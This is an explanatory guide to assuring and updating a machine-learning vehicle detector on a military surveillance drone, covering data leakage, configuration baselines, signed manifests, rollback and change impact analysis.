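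After splitting the data, the team can search for copies that ended up in both the training and test sets. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) did this for 20 portions of seven public image datasets. The researchers used a trained model to turn each image into a list of numbers, then compared the lists. They counted images with a similarity of at least 0.98 as identical and those from 0.95 to 0.98 as nearly identical. Identical images usually made up less than 3% of a test set and nearly identical ones up to 7%, with a combined maximum of 10%.

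These are low estimates, because Ramos and colleagues chose strict thresholds to avoid false alarms. In their trial, the 0.95 threshold caught every unaltered copy but only 16% of copies that they had flipped, cropped, recoloured or otherwise changed. A search that finds no copies is therefore weak evidence that there is no leakage, and cannot replace splitting the data by flight.

### Who holds the independent test set

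A test team that doesn't report to the developers should hold the independent images. The ministry gives verification data to a separate team, and DoD's manual bars testers from sharing the independent set with developers. DoD's guidebook says testers should insist on being the authority that accredits this data, which means formally accepting it for a particular use. When the guidebook came out in February 2025, there was no official guidance on how to meet the department's data accreditation rules.

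The manual also requires the independent set to have "no common instance" with the others. Read literally, this permits leakage, because two frames taken a twenty-fifth of a second apart count as different instances. The test plan for version 1.5 should require "no common flight" instead.

Custody of test data gets harder to maintain with each update. When version 1.4 failed on certain images, the test team may have sent them to the developers to help them fix the fault. Those images are now development data and can't serve as independent evidence for version 1.5. Detailed feedback has a similar but weaker effect. If testers report that the detector misses ambulances beside trees, the developers will work on that problem, and the next score on the same test set will overstate the general improvement.

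The test team should therefore log what it releases and to whom, give developers scores rather than images by default, and keep adding images from new flights. Under DoD's manual, the independent set is expected to grow over time. The team should keep the older images distinguishable from the new ones, since versions 1.4 and 1.5 can be compared fairly only on the same images.

### Synthetic images and deliberate corruption

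The developers have no pictures of ambulances in falling snow, so they might paint snow onto existing pictures. The ministry warns that a model can pick up on features a person wouldn't notice (paragraph 163). Even if the snow looks real to an analyst, the detector might learn the texture that the painting software produces. DoD's guidebook suggests comparing the statistical patterns of real and synthetic data, and checking during training whether the model performs differently on the two. A small difference is reassuring, but the developers can measure it only in conditions for which they have some real images.

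An altered image must stay in the same set as its original. If the developers painted snow onto a summer picture from version 1.4's independent test set and then trained on the result, they would leak test data into training. Synthetic images of ambulances may well help the detector learn, but an approver should be reluctant to accept a claim about its performance in real snowfall that rests on those images alone.

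Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data so that the model learns a fault. Ordinary tests may miss the fault because it may appear only in circumstances they don't include. The ministry therefore requires teams to document the history of all training and test data, including third-party data, partly to make sure that an adversary hasn't introduced vulnerabilities (paragraph 202). For the winter images, this means knowing who could alter the files or labels at each stage and checking that what arrived matches what was sent. File fingerprints help to show that the files haven't changed since the fingerprints were taken, but not that the files were sound at that time. The test images should also reach the test team by a different route from the training images, so that nobody can corrupt both the detector and the evidence about it.

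### Data that nobody can fully trace

Developers usually build an image detector by starting with weights that someone else has trained on millions of public images, then training further on their own images. The drone project's staff may be unable to list those public images, even if the supplier hasn't withheld the list. Every test benchmark that Ramos and colleagues studied had images in the large datasets used for this early training. A public benchmark is therefore poor evidence for a detector built this way. Unpublished test flights avoid most of that problem, but they can't show what else the starting weights contain.

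The safety case has to state plainly that the developers don't know which images shaped the starting weights. It could add that claims about version 1.5 therefore rest on tests of the finished model, not on the weights' full history. When suppliers use third-party software or data, the ministry requires them to argue convincingly that confidence in the result is still justified (paragraph 201). Wide use of the weights is not a convincing argument, but good results on independent flights could be part of one.

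Data from allies is usually easier to trace, but the team has to ask for the details. A responsible AI senior officer must be satisfied that foreign data meets British policy before the project uses it (paragraph 113). Allies may also use similar terms differently. In the Australian government's guidance, *Data*, a "test dataset" is for judging the final model on unseen data, whereas British "test data" is for the developers' use. If an ally uses a single label for lorries and ambulances, the team has to relabel the images or do without them.

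Records can also be missing or classified above the approver's clearance. If a unit has deleted the original video, nobody can use it to settle a doubtful label. If the approver lacks the clearance to see the records, a cleared person outside the development team can inspect them and sign a statement of what they checked. The safety case should then say that the approver is relying on that person's statement.

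An unknown history is more serious in test data than in training data. Good tests may expose a fault that the detector learned from bad training images, but bad test images can hide it. If the team can't establish where a group of test images came from, it should normally replace them. With training images, the team can remove them and retrain, test more heavily in the conditions they cover, or make a narrower claim.

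### A data record for the winter images

DoD's guidebook recommends a data card, a short document that gives a dataset's source, purpose, dates, contents, alterations and known limitations. The record below adds the other details an approver of version 1.5 would need. The ambulance entries deserve the closest reading because all the developers' winter test results for ambulances come from one vehicle.

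| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Winter images, version 3; contact: detector project data manager |
| Source and purpose | 22 project flights, flown to train the detector; 8 allied flights, flown for a rescue exercise |
| Dates and places | 12 January to 27 February 2026; two valleys and an airfield |
| Sensors | Drone's current camera on project flights; similar camera on allied flights, with images resized to match |
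| Contents | 9,000 real images showing 11,700 cars, 3,600 lorries, 1,440 buses, 900 military vehicles and 360 ambulances |
| Ambulances | Six vehicles on seven flights; none in falling snow; most on cleared roads |
| Labelling | Project staff labelled all images, including allied ones, under winter instructions, issue 2; ground log used where available |
| Labeller agreement | 93% on 600 random vehicles (κ = 0.87); all lorries and ambulances labelled twice, with 48 disagreements settled by a third person |
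| Filtering | One frame kept every two seconds; 1,200 allied helicopter images removed |
| Synthetic content | 2,000 extra images with painted snowfall, made only from training images and used only for training |
| Split | By flight: 20 for training (6,000 images), 5 for tuning (1,500) and 5 for developer testing (1,500) |
| Ambulances in each set | Four vehicles in training, one in tuning, one in developer testing |
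| Leakage check | No vehicle known to be an ambulance appears in two sets; similarity search found 12 close matches from two flights over one car park, now in the same set |
| Independent test set | Ten other flights, collected and held by the test team under a separate record |
| Custody | Three named staff can alter files; allied files checked against the sender's fingerprints on arrival |
| Rights | Ministry owns project images; ally permits training and testing but not transfer to other countries |
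| Classification | Official-Sensitive, reviewed for the combined dataset |
| Changes | Version 1: 10,200 images. Version 2: helicopter images removed. Version 3: 22 lorry and ambulance labels corrected |
| Known gaps | Original video deleted for three allied training flights; no ground log for any allied flight; no evidence on real ambulances in falling snow |

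## Fixing a baseline, numbering versions and preparing a rollback

The data record identifies the winter images that the developers used, but many other things determine how version 1.5 behaves in flight. Two drones with identical weights could label the same ambulance differently if they shrink their camera images in different ways before the model receives them. An approver therefore needs a baseline, which is an approved, frozen and uniquely identified set of items that the team can judge later changes against. A manifest lists those items.

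### What belongs in the baseline

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, recommends controlling "any element that may affect the behaviour of the final system". It names the training and test data, the algorithm, the training process and the finished model. For the drone, the list has to include everything between the camera and the analyst's screen.

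| Item to freeze | What fails if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Source code | Nobody can retrain the model, or check whether a fault lies in the program around it |
| Dataset versions | The team can't trace a fault to the data or show that training and test images were separate |
| Weights | The test report doesn't refer to any identifiable model |
| Training settings and random seeds | A retrained model differs from the old one for reasons that nobody can separate from the intended change |
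| Preprocessing | The model receives images with a different size or colour from those it learned on, and accuracy drops without any error message |
| Decision thresholds | Test figures for missed vehicles and false alarms stop applying |
| Libraries | The old model may not load, or may round numbers differently |
| Compiler and drivers | The same code may run differently or not at all |
| Target hardware | Speed and accuracy measured in a laboratory may not hold on the drone |
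| Test sets | The team can't compare two versions on the same images |
| Test results for each image | The team knows the total score but not which vehicles the model got wrong |

Small items such as settings files are easy to forget. The detector gives each possible vehicle a score from 0 to 1, and the ground station hides the box for any that score below a threshold held in a settings file. An ambulance that scores 0.55 appears on the analyst's screen when the threshold is 0.5 but disappears if somebody raises it to 0.6, even though the model's weights are the same.

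### Configuration management

JSP 936 requires configuration management for the data behind a model. Engineers applied configuration management to whole products long before they used machine learning. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 945 MOD Policy for Configuration Management* (2021) makes it compulsory for the ministry's organisations that develop, buy or support military equipment, and allows departures only in exceptional circumstances. Each organisation must put a competent person in charge of it. Off-the-shelf products are included unless the organisation justifies leaving them out and shows that it has dealt with the risk. JSP 945 doesn't mention machine learning, but it applies to software, so it covers the detector.

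The project first plans who will do what and when. It then identifies its configuration items, the parts whose versions it will control separately. The guidance in Part 2 of the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 945 MOD Policy for Configuration Management* (2022) suggests choosing parts whose failure would affect safety and parts that appear in several products. The detector's weights, settings file and preprocessing code should each be an item, because any of them can change without the others.

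After that, anyone who wants to retrain the detector submits a numbered proposal that describes the change, the items it affects, its cost and the risks of making it or not making it. A configuration control board, or a committee under it, decides on major changes with users, safety specialists and the design organisation present. A smaller group of specialists can approve minor ones. The board agrees what counts as minor, but it should not classify changes to a learned model by their size. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 changes one number but could hide every ambulance that scores between those values.

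Status accounting records each item's past and present versions, pending and rejected change proposals, and the progress of approved changes. The ministry accepts that a spreadsheet may be enough. For a fleet, the record has to show which baseline each drone currently carries, because some drones may still run an older version after version 1.5 is approved.

Finally, auditors check whether the item meets its requirements without undesirable side effects (a functional audit) and whether the item as built matches its documents (a physical audit). The ministry also wants them to assess any differences between the production item and the development item that went through the functional audit. For version 1.5, this means confirming that the drone carries the same file that the test team scored, rather than one edited after the test.

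American defence officials have proposed similar controls. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that each programme have a process for reviewing modifications and for verifying that only correct configurations are in use. It lists retraining as a common modification. The proposal doesn't have the force of the British directive.

### Hashes, signatures and registries

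Auditors check whether two weights files are identical by comparing their hashes. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

The fingerprints on the allied winter images were hashes, and hashes have the same limit when used to check a model. A match shows that the file is unchanged, not that it is safe. If the developers recorded the hash of a model that labels every ambulance as a lorry, every drone would pass the check and have the fault. A hash also doesn't show who recorded it, and an attacker who can replace the weights can often replace a hash stored beside them.

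To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to sign the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this content, but not that they tested it. A project can make testing a requirement by giving the test team its own key and letting it sign only files it has tested.

A model usually consists of several files, and OpenSSF Model Signing, a format from an open-source security industry group, signs them together. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software lists each file's path and hash, then covers the whole list with one signature. Users of NVIDIA's models, for example, can therefore verify weights and configuration files as a unit. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the signing tool, which uses an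 identity provider to check a signature against the signer's claimed identity. A classified network may have no connection to such a provider, but OpenSSF Model Signing also supports ordinary key pairs.

The check covers only the files that the user includes. IBM's instructions for verifying its models exclude some version-control files, which is harmless, but a thresholds file on the same exclusion list would go unchecked. OpenSSF has announced plans to add training data sources, model version and hardware to the signed information. A project can already record these details in its own manifest and include it among the signed files.

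Many teams keep their models in a model registry, a database that stores each version with its hashes, data, test results and approval status. Registries often let users attach a label such as "latest" to one version and later move it to another. If the drone's installer fetches the version labelled "latest", a developer who uploads an experimental model at the wrong moment could send it into flight. The installer should fetch the model by its hash instead.

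### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. The program's owner can use it to check quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects them, and the Department of Defense's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) lists monitoring it as a build-phase task. The current general standard is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published in July with partners from 13 other countries. It adds a hash for each component and a signature by the list's author. But the hash is for executable files, and the list may leave out files that aren't code, so a supplier could arguably omit the model's weights.

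The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had already closed much of this gap in May with a set of minimum elements for an AI software bill of materials. The seven groups of elements cover the bill itself, the system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance. They include hashes for models and datasets, the earlier models from which a model descends, and a link to a list of hardware components. The elements are voluntary, and the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects them to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

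The agencies wrote both documents for security, and a safety case needs more. The G7 performance entries cover things like uptime and response time, with no separate entry for random seeds, decision thresholds or the number of ambulances the detector misses. A supplier could therefore provide a complete bill for a poor detector. Even for security, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says a bill is not enough by itself and wants owners to connect it to tools that look for vulnerabilities. The drone project can use the bill for its software and data, and put the missing items in the manifest.

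### Running a model again and training it again

Engineers who call a model reproducible may mean any of three very different things: that the same weights give the same answers, that retraining gives the same weights, or that retraining gives a model that performs about as well as the original.

Getting the same outputs from the same weights is the easiest part. The team saves some reference images with the baseline, along with the boxes and scores the detector produced for them. After each installation, an engineer runs the detector on these images again and compares the new outputs with the saved ones. They should match on the approved hardware and software, though another processor may produce slightly different numbers.

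Retraining to identical weights is much harder. For ordinary software, the Ministry of Defence recommends that auditors generate the program again and check that the result is identical to what the supplier delivered. The detector's developers could try the same by reusing the random seeds, the numbers that fix the sequence of random choices in training. That often isn't enough. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs, and computers round after each step. In the common 32-bit number format,

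(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

because the 1 in the first sum is lost to rounding. The differences in training are usually far smaller, but each step builds on the last, so they can grow. Developers can force a fixed order for many operations, usually at some cost in speed, and must then keep the same processor and libraries as well.

If the weights differ, the performance may too. Adelard warns that even the order of the training data can significantly affect the resulting model, but gives no figure. The variation depends on the model, the data and how rare each type of vehicle is, so the developers have to measure it on their own detector rather than rely on a figure from someone else's.

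Suppose they train version 1.5 five times, changing only the seed, and try each model on 400 ambulance images from their own summer test data. The models get 372, 365, 378, 360 and 370 right. The mean is 369, and the standard deviation is

s = √[(3² + 4² + 9² + 9² + 1²) / (5 − 1)] = √47 ≈ 6.9 images

or about 1.7 percentage points. In this invented case the best and worst runs are 4.5 points apart, though nobody changed the data. If the developers had trained once with the winter images and once without, and found a difference of two points on ambulances, they couldn't have told whether the winter images or the seed had caused it.

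The developers may release the model that got 378 images right, but they chose it using images they could see, so the accuracy figure in the safety case has to come from the independent test set.

For a frozen model, the safety case depends on the same weights giving the same answers, because the evidence is about one weights file, the one used in flight. Retraining that reproduces identical weights is useful when investigators suspect tampering or want to confirm that the listed data produced the weights, but few projects will find it worth requiring. Similar performance after retraining matters if the team wants to rely on its training process, for instance to justify fewer tests next winter. The team would need more than one training run to support that argument. If the team loses the weights file, it can't retrain and keep using the old test report, even if it recorded the seeds carefully.

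### A version number in four parts

An engineer can't tell from the name "version 1.5" which part of the baseline has changed. A longer version number can show this by numbering each part separately. In such a number, M stands for the weights, D for the training data and S for settings outside the weights, such as thresholds and preprocessing. H stands for the hardware and the drivers and libraries that run the model on it.

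| Event | Full number |
|---|---|
| Version 1.4 in service | M1.4-D1-S1-H1 |
| Retraining with winter images, thresholds reset | M1.5-D2-S2-H1 |
| A higher threshold for one mission | M1.5-D2-S3-H1 |
| A new onboard processor | M1.5-D2-S2-H2 |
| Retraining on the same data with a new seed | M1.6-D2-S2-H1 |

Any change to the weights file produces a new M number, even without retraining, such as when engineers convert the weights to a more compact number format to suit the new processor. Correcting a spelling mistake in the manifest produces only a new issue of the manifest. CISA makes the same separation by giving a bill of materials its own version number.

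The size of a change in version number is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Developers of ordinary software often reserve small steps for changes that shouldn't disturb existing users, but going from M1.4 to M1.5 may alter the detector's answer for any image. Nobody should use the version number to decide how much testing to do.

Local variants quickly increase the number of baselines. Medical services in some countries display a red crescent instead of a red cross, so a unit there may need a detector trained on different images. With two models, three threshold settings for different missions and two processors, the fleet has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible baselines. Keeping the previous version of each for rollback makes 24. The Ministry of Defence expects change control to manage every variant in use and to preserve backward compatibility where a project needs it. Not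 every variant needs a full set of tests, but the project needs a reason to think that the existing evidence covers each one. Approving fewer variants usually takes less work. If the units need only five of the twelve combinations, the project can list those five and configure the installer to reject the rest.

### Preparing a rollback

The British Ministry of Defence briefly mentions rollback in its guidance, noting that a baseline may serve as a "fall-back point" if an update goes badly. It doesn't explain how to prepare a rollback, which requires more than a copy of the old weights.

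The team has to keep version 1.4 in a form that runs on its current drones, including the onboard program, libraries, drivers, settings and a working installer. The team tested version 1.4 only on the old processor, as M1.4-D1-S1-H1. Once every drone has the new processor, the team will have no approved version 1.4 to go back to, even though the weights are still in the registry. It must either test M1.4-D1-S1-H2 before it needs to roll back or keep enough old processors in store.

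Other equipment may also have changed. Suppose version 1.5 adds a field to its output that marks snow-covered ground, and the ground station now rejects messages without it. Returning the drones to version 1.4 would leave analysts with no boxes. The ground station should be able to read both formats until the project retires version 1.4. Otherwise the project will have to roll back the ground station too, and the owner of the ground station's safety case needs to agree to that in advance.

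Somebody must have the authority to act. After delivery, the power to change equipment normally passes from the supplier to the ministry's delivery team leader, and a control board won't meet during a night mission. The guidance allows local approval of a major change for speed, provided that the board or committee ratifies it later. The drone project could use this to let the detachment commander switch the detector off at once and a named duty engineer reinstall a listed baseline, but neither should be able to improvise a new combination.

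A rehearsal shows whether the rollback plan works before the unit has to rely on it. An engineer takes one drone, reinstalls version 1.4 from the stored files, runs the reference images and checks that the log and the ground station show the right version. The plan might allow 20 minutes, but the rehearsal might take two hours because the installer has to contact a licence server that the unit can't reach from the field.

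The old version must also still be acceptable in current conditions. Version 1.4 isn't approved over snow, so in January the fallback is to switch off the detector and have analysts search the unmarked video. Even in June, version 1.4 may have a security flaw discovered after its release, or the local ambulances may have new markings. Running version 1.4 on recent test images every few months while version 1.5 is in service would reveal some of these problems before anyone has to rely on the old version.

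### A manifest for version 1.5

The invented manifest below brings these items together. It shows only the first characters of each hash.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Baseline | M1.5-D2-S2-H1; manifest issue 1 |
| Approved use | Daylight, with or without snow on the ground; not in falling snow |
| Weights | One file; SHA-256 7c41e9… |
| Source code | Training code, release 31; onboard program, release 18 |
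| Training data | Summer images, version 6; winter images, version 3 |
| Training settings | Settings file 12; seed 4417; supplier's starting weights, SHA-256 b20f5a… |
| Preprocessing | Images reduced to 1,280 × 720 pixels; colour profile 4 |
| Decision threshold | 0.50 for every type of vehicle |
| Libraries, compiler and drivers | Exact versions in the bill of materials, issue 2 |
| Hardware | Original onboard processor; current camera |
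| Independent test sets | Summer set, version 4; winter set, version 1 |
| Test results | Test report 1.5, issue 1; boxes and scores stored for every image |
| Installation check | 200 reference images with expected outputs |
| Rollback | M1.4-D1-S1-H1; not approved over snow; rehearsed 3 September 2026 |
| Signatures | Test team; release authority |

Suppose in January 2027 an analyst notices the detector labelling an ambulance as a lorry. The mission log contains the image, the full version number, the hash of the weights the drone loaded and the detector's scores (0.61 for a lorry and 0.34 for an ambulance). The hash matches the manifest, so the drone had the right file. If the log had recorded only "version 1.5", the investigators could not rule out a mistaken threshold or a stray file from the developers.

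They run the saved image through the same baseline on a spare processor and get the same scores, so a fault in that drone is unlikely. The threshold didn't cause the error either, because the detector gave "lorry" the highest score and lowering the threshold wouldn't change that. The error comes from either the weights or the image preprocessing.

The investigators follow the manifest to version 3 of the winter images. According to that version's data record, most of the ambulances were on cleared roads, whereas the ambulance in the mission image was parked on snow. The developers had worried that the detector might learn to treat bare tarmac as a sign of an ambulance, and it appears to have done so.

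The test report gives a single figure for all winter ambulances, so it doesn't show how well the detector recognised those parked on snow. The test team kept the result for each image, however, and can sort the ambulances by the ground beneath them. It finds only one parked on snow, seen on a single flight, so the tests had hardly covered the situation in which the detector failed.

One wrong label doesn't prove the explanation, so the test team arranges to photograph several ambulances both on snow and on cleared ground. Until then, the only evidence that version 1.5 recognises ambulances over snow comes from one parked vehicle. The risk owner suspends the detector for flights over snow. Version 1.4 was never approved for those flights, so the analysts go back to searching the video themselves.

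## Working out which evidence survives a change

Before release, a change impact analysis could have exposed the gap in version 1.5's evidence on ambulances parked on snow. This analysis identifies which claims and evidence in the safety case a change affects. The team uses the results to decide what to test again and who has to approve the new version.

### Five steps for the winter update

The team first describes the change, which it can do by comparing the old and new manifests line by line. Version 1.5 has new weights, new training data and reset thresholds. It is also approved for use over snow, which version 1.4 never was. The four-part version number doesn't record changes in approved use, so a team that compares only version numbers will miss the most important part of this update.

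Next, the team looks for the hazards and claims that the change could affect. It helps to start from the new weights and find every claim that rests on a test of the detector, and also to start from each hazard and ask how the change could make it more likely. The second search can reveal problems missing from the safety case, such as snow covering the red cross on an ambulance's roof. Paterson and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose designers had missed the hazard that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the tissue. The problem emerged only during deployment, and the project had to reopen its hazard analysis.

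The team then marks each piece of evidence as valid if nothing it depends on has changed, doubtful if something has changed but the result may still hold, or void if it can't support the claim for the new version.

| Evidence | Mark for version 1.5 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4's test results on ambulances | Void | They measure different weights; kept for comparison |
| Independent summer test images | Valid | The developers still haven't seen them |
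| Record of how staff labelled the summer images | Valid | Retraining didn't alter those images or labels |
| Trial of version 1.4 with analysts | Doubtful | Version 1.5 may make different mistakes, and the trial included no snow |
| Speed of the detector on the drone | Doubtful | The processor is the same, but snowy scenes may produce more boxes |
| Tests of the height limit in the flight software | Valid | That software doesn't use the detector's output |

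For each piece of evidence that is doubtful or void, the team chooses a new test, explains why the old result still applies, or narrows the claim. If it had done this for the claim "version 1.5 recognises ambulances over snow", someone would have had to count the ambulances parked on snow. A new test may not remove the doubt. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield et al., 2021) allows for repeated verification that is too weak to do so, and keeps the doubt attached to the claim.

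Finally, under JSP 936 the risk owner must be satisfied before a team reuses a retrained model, so version 1.5 needs the risk owner's approval however few images the developers added.

### Software that searches the safety case

An engineer can overlook a dependency in a long safety case. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, built a research prototype to help prevent this. Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that brakes when a camera model detects an obstacle. They store the safety case in a database as a tree of claims and evidence, and tag each item with terms such as "braking distance". When something changes, an engineer searches for the relevant tags, and the tool shows invalid evidence in red.

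Cheng and colleagues also turn evidence into formulas that a computer can check. In the factory, false alarms count as a nuisance rather than a danger because anything following the vehicle keeps far enough back to stop in time. The formula includes that distance as a condition. If traffic in another factory follows more closely, the condition fails, and so does the claim that false alarms are not dangerous, even though the model is the same.

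The drone's safety case could treat false boxes in the same way. Suppose an analyst needs 3 seconds to check a box and can spend 45 seconds of each minute on checking. The claim that false boxes do no harm then holds only while

n × 3 ≤ 45

where n is the number of boxes per minute. In summer n is 7, which takes 21 seconds. If version 1.5 keeps marking snow-covered rocks as cars and n rises to 18, checking takes 54 seconds and the claim is void.

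Cheng and colleagues describe three possible responses to a change. If all the evidence remains valid, the team updates the stored figures and closes the task. If some evidence has become invalid, the team tries to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. If the old argument no longer fits, people have to rewrite it, for example if the model switches from drawing boxes to labelling every pixel. Collecting more data needs care, because if a team retrains and retests until a claim passes, the claim may have passed by luck.

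The search finds only recorded dependencies, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that an argument may have gaps. They suggest that teams could also repeat some of the original tests when every item appears valid, which seems a sensible precaution for any retrained model.

### Where an update re-enters AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine-learning components, gives the team a more orderly way to find what a change has reopened. It has six stages. At the end of each, the team fills in a template for one part of the safety argument. Different changes to the detector would re-enter at different stages:

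1. **Scoping.** The team decides which of the system's safety requirements apply to the detector, and describes the system and its surroundings. A new use or a new operating condition re-enters here.
2. **Requirements.** It turns those safety requirements into measurable ones. A stricter limit on missed ambulances re-enters here.
3. **Data management.** It specifies, collects and checks the data. More images of conditions already covered re-enter here.
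4. **Model learning.** It trains candidate models, chooses one and logs its reasons. Retraining on the same data with a new random seed re-enters here.
5. **Verification.** It tests the chosen model on data that the developers haven't used. New independent test images re-enter here, even if the model hasn't changed.
6. **Deployment.** It checks the model on the intended hardware and software, within the whole system. A new processor or library re-enters here.

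Later stages use the results of earlier ones, so a change made to the model at one stage normally has to be carried through all the stages after it. Hawkins and colleagues explain that the team may also have to go back after a failed test and revisit the training, the data or even the requirements.

The winter images belong at stage 1 because snow is a new operating condition, even though they look like a change to the data, which would put them at stage 3. At stages 1 and 2, the team would have to ask whether ambulances parked on snow need their own requirement. If the team starts at stage 3, it can collect good winter images and pass every test without asking that question.

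A team that changes a library can usually start at stage 6. Paterson and colleagues want the team to verify that the newer library is compatible with the old one, and they apply this stage to later updates as well as to the first release. The team also has to revise its log of the mistakes it expects the model to make. Hawkins and colleagues use this log to plan how the rest of the system will respond to those mistakes. For example, if the log lists ambulances labelled as lorries but version 1.5 labels them as buses, the log is little help in planning that response.

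AMLAS covers only the learned component and relies on a separate safety process for the whole system. Paterson and colleagues also leave open how to monitor whether test evidence remains valid throughout a model's life.

### York's proposal to reuse part of the argument

Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) write in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that a retrained model currently needs a full assessment and a new safety case. They want the work to be proportionate to the change. They call their approach transfer assurance, after transfer learning, in which developers keep much of a trained model fixed and retrain the rest. The team would similarly keep parts of the safety case fixed and reassess the others.

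The process starts before the first release, when the team finds the assumptions in the safety case that would invalidate the argument if they became false, and builds monitors for them. For example, a model with an accuracy of 0.87 might meet the object of concern once every 10 hours. If 0.87 is the chance of a correct answer, the model makes a mistake about once every 77 hours, since 0.13 × 0.1 = 0.013 mistakes per hour. If it starts to meet the object every hour, it makes a mistake about every 8 hours, so the risk is ten times as high even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

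When a monitor raises an alert or a developer wants to make an improvement, Picardi and colleagues expect people who understand the safety case, not software, to assess the effect and write a change impact report. Those people may decide to restrict how the system is used instead of retraining it. If they retrain it, they should choose a training method that also reduces the assurance work. For a new subclass of object, the team would justify the new data and labels, but new assurance work on the old data and the frozen parts of the model "may be unnecessary".

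This remains a proposal. Picardi and colleagues illustrate it with short examples, but they don't retrain a model to compare a partial assessment with a full one. They say they have no strategy yet for partly assuring a model that learns in increments. There is also no guidance on when to collect more data, when to divide a class into subclasses and when to narrow the claim.

In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson found that methods for updating models were scarce and typically couldn't provide the assurance that safety-critical systems need. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still lists rules for carrying evidence forward as future work. It suggests that an update may need only local checks if the component keeps its interface contract, the agreed form of its inputs and outputs. Keeping the contract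 is a weak test for the detector, because version 1.5 could keep the same five labels and attach them to the wrong vehicles.

### The case against reuse

Picardi and colleagues concede the main objection to their own proposal, that nobody may be able to predict how even a small change in the training data will affect a model. Engineers therefore have no grounds for exempting any behaviour from testing. On this view, they must treat reusing an old result as unsafe unless they can prove that it still applies.

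Suppose the developers try to meet this objection by freezing 90% of version 1.4's weights, in the early layers that detect edges and textures, and retraining the rest on summer and winter images. The retrained layers still determine the label for every image, and the claims that matter for safety are all about labels, so version 1.4's results on ambulances are still void. The team can confirm with a hash that the frozen weights are unchanged, but this shows only that the frozen layers will process a given image exactly as before. Freezing therefore saves the approver very little testing, even though it saves the developers a lot of training.

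A different design would preserve more of the evidence. The drone could carry version 1.4 unchanged, along with a separate winter model and a switch that selects the winter model when there is snow. Suppose the switch wrongly selects the winter model for 2% of ambulance images without snow. Even if the winter model got all of those wrong, accuracy on ambulances without snow would fall by at most 2 percentage points, say from 94% to 92%. The team could still use the old results after allowing for that drop. However, it would need good evidence for the 2% figure, and it would have to maintain two models on the drone.

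For ordinary retraining, the objection is right about the old test results but much weaker against the rest of the safety case. *The missing link* (2021) describes a safety case for the models that help self-driving cars perceive their surroundings. Its claims and test datasets depend on the task, not on the particular model. After retraining, the team rechecks the performance figures at the bottom of the argument and recalculates the claims above them. The drone project could likewise keep its claims and summer test images and replace every score.

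How much time reusing evidence would save also depends on the kind of test. At 25 images a second, a computer can run 10,000 stored images through the detector in under seven minutes, so there is little reason to skip any of them. A flying trial with analysts may take weeks to arrange. Transfer assurance would be most useful if it could show when a trial is unnecessary, but a wrong answer there would also be the hardest to notice, because stored images don't show how analysts react to a new pattern of mistakes.

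### Approving a plan of changes in advance

American medical device regulation offers a precedent for settling some of these questions early. A manufacturer normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. A law of December 2022 lets manufacturers ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again for each one.

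FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts of a plan. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass criteria, and how the manufacturer will install the update and inform users. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all changes together. The current version of the guidance (2025) keeps these three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the current version also covers when a modification still needs a new submission.

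Under the 2024 text, if a change fails the manufacturer's own pass criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out, unless it finds a cause unrelated to the plan and tests again. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission. Without these rules, a manufacturer could relax the criteria after seeing a disappointing result.

A plan for the detector might allow retraining with more images of conditions already approved and moving the decision threshold within the range 0.45 to 0.55. Before any unit is waiting for the update, the risk owner could decide who holds the test images, how many more ambulances the new version may miss, who signs the release and what to tell analysts. The plan would also help meet JSP 936's requirement for processes to assure models that a team intends to modify.

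Defence projects would have to keep these plans narrow. FDA requires changes to stay within the device's intended use, and it considers most wider changes too difficult to judge in advance. Military uses can change within days. If commanders began to use the detector's labels to help choose targets, mislabelling an ambulance would be far more dangerous, and limits set for surveillance would no longer be appropriate. An enemy can also respond to the detector. If it started painting red crosses on military lorries, a new version of the detector could pass every test in the plan and still mislabel them, because the test images predate the trick. The plan should lapse when the mission or the threat changes materially, and someone outside the development team should decide when that has happened.

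Secrecy is another difference. The FDA recommends a public summary of the planned changes and test methods. Publishing a plan to improve the detector in falling snow would reveal that it is weaker in those conditions, and an enemy could move during snowfall to avoid detection.

Even medicine has little experience with these plans so far. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most manufacturers of such devices weren't using them, according to a study of 2023 to 2025 by Patryk Dabek and colleagues. The FDA model is a good source for what to put in a plan, but it isn't yet strong evidence that these plans keep frequently updated models safe.

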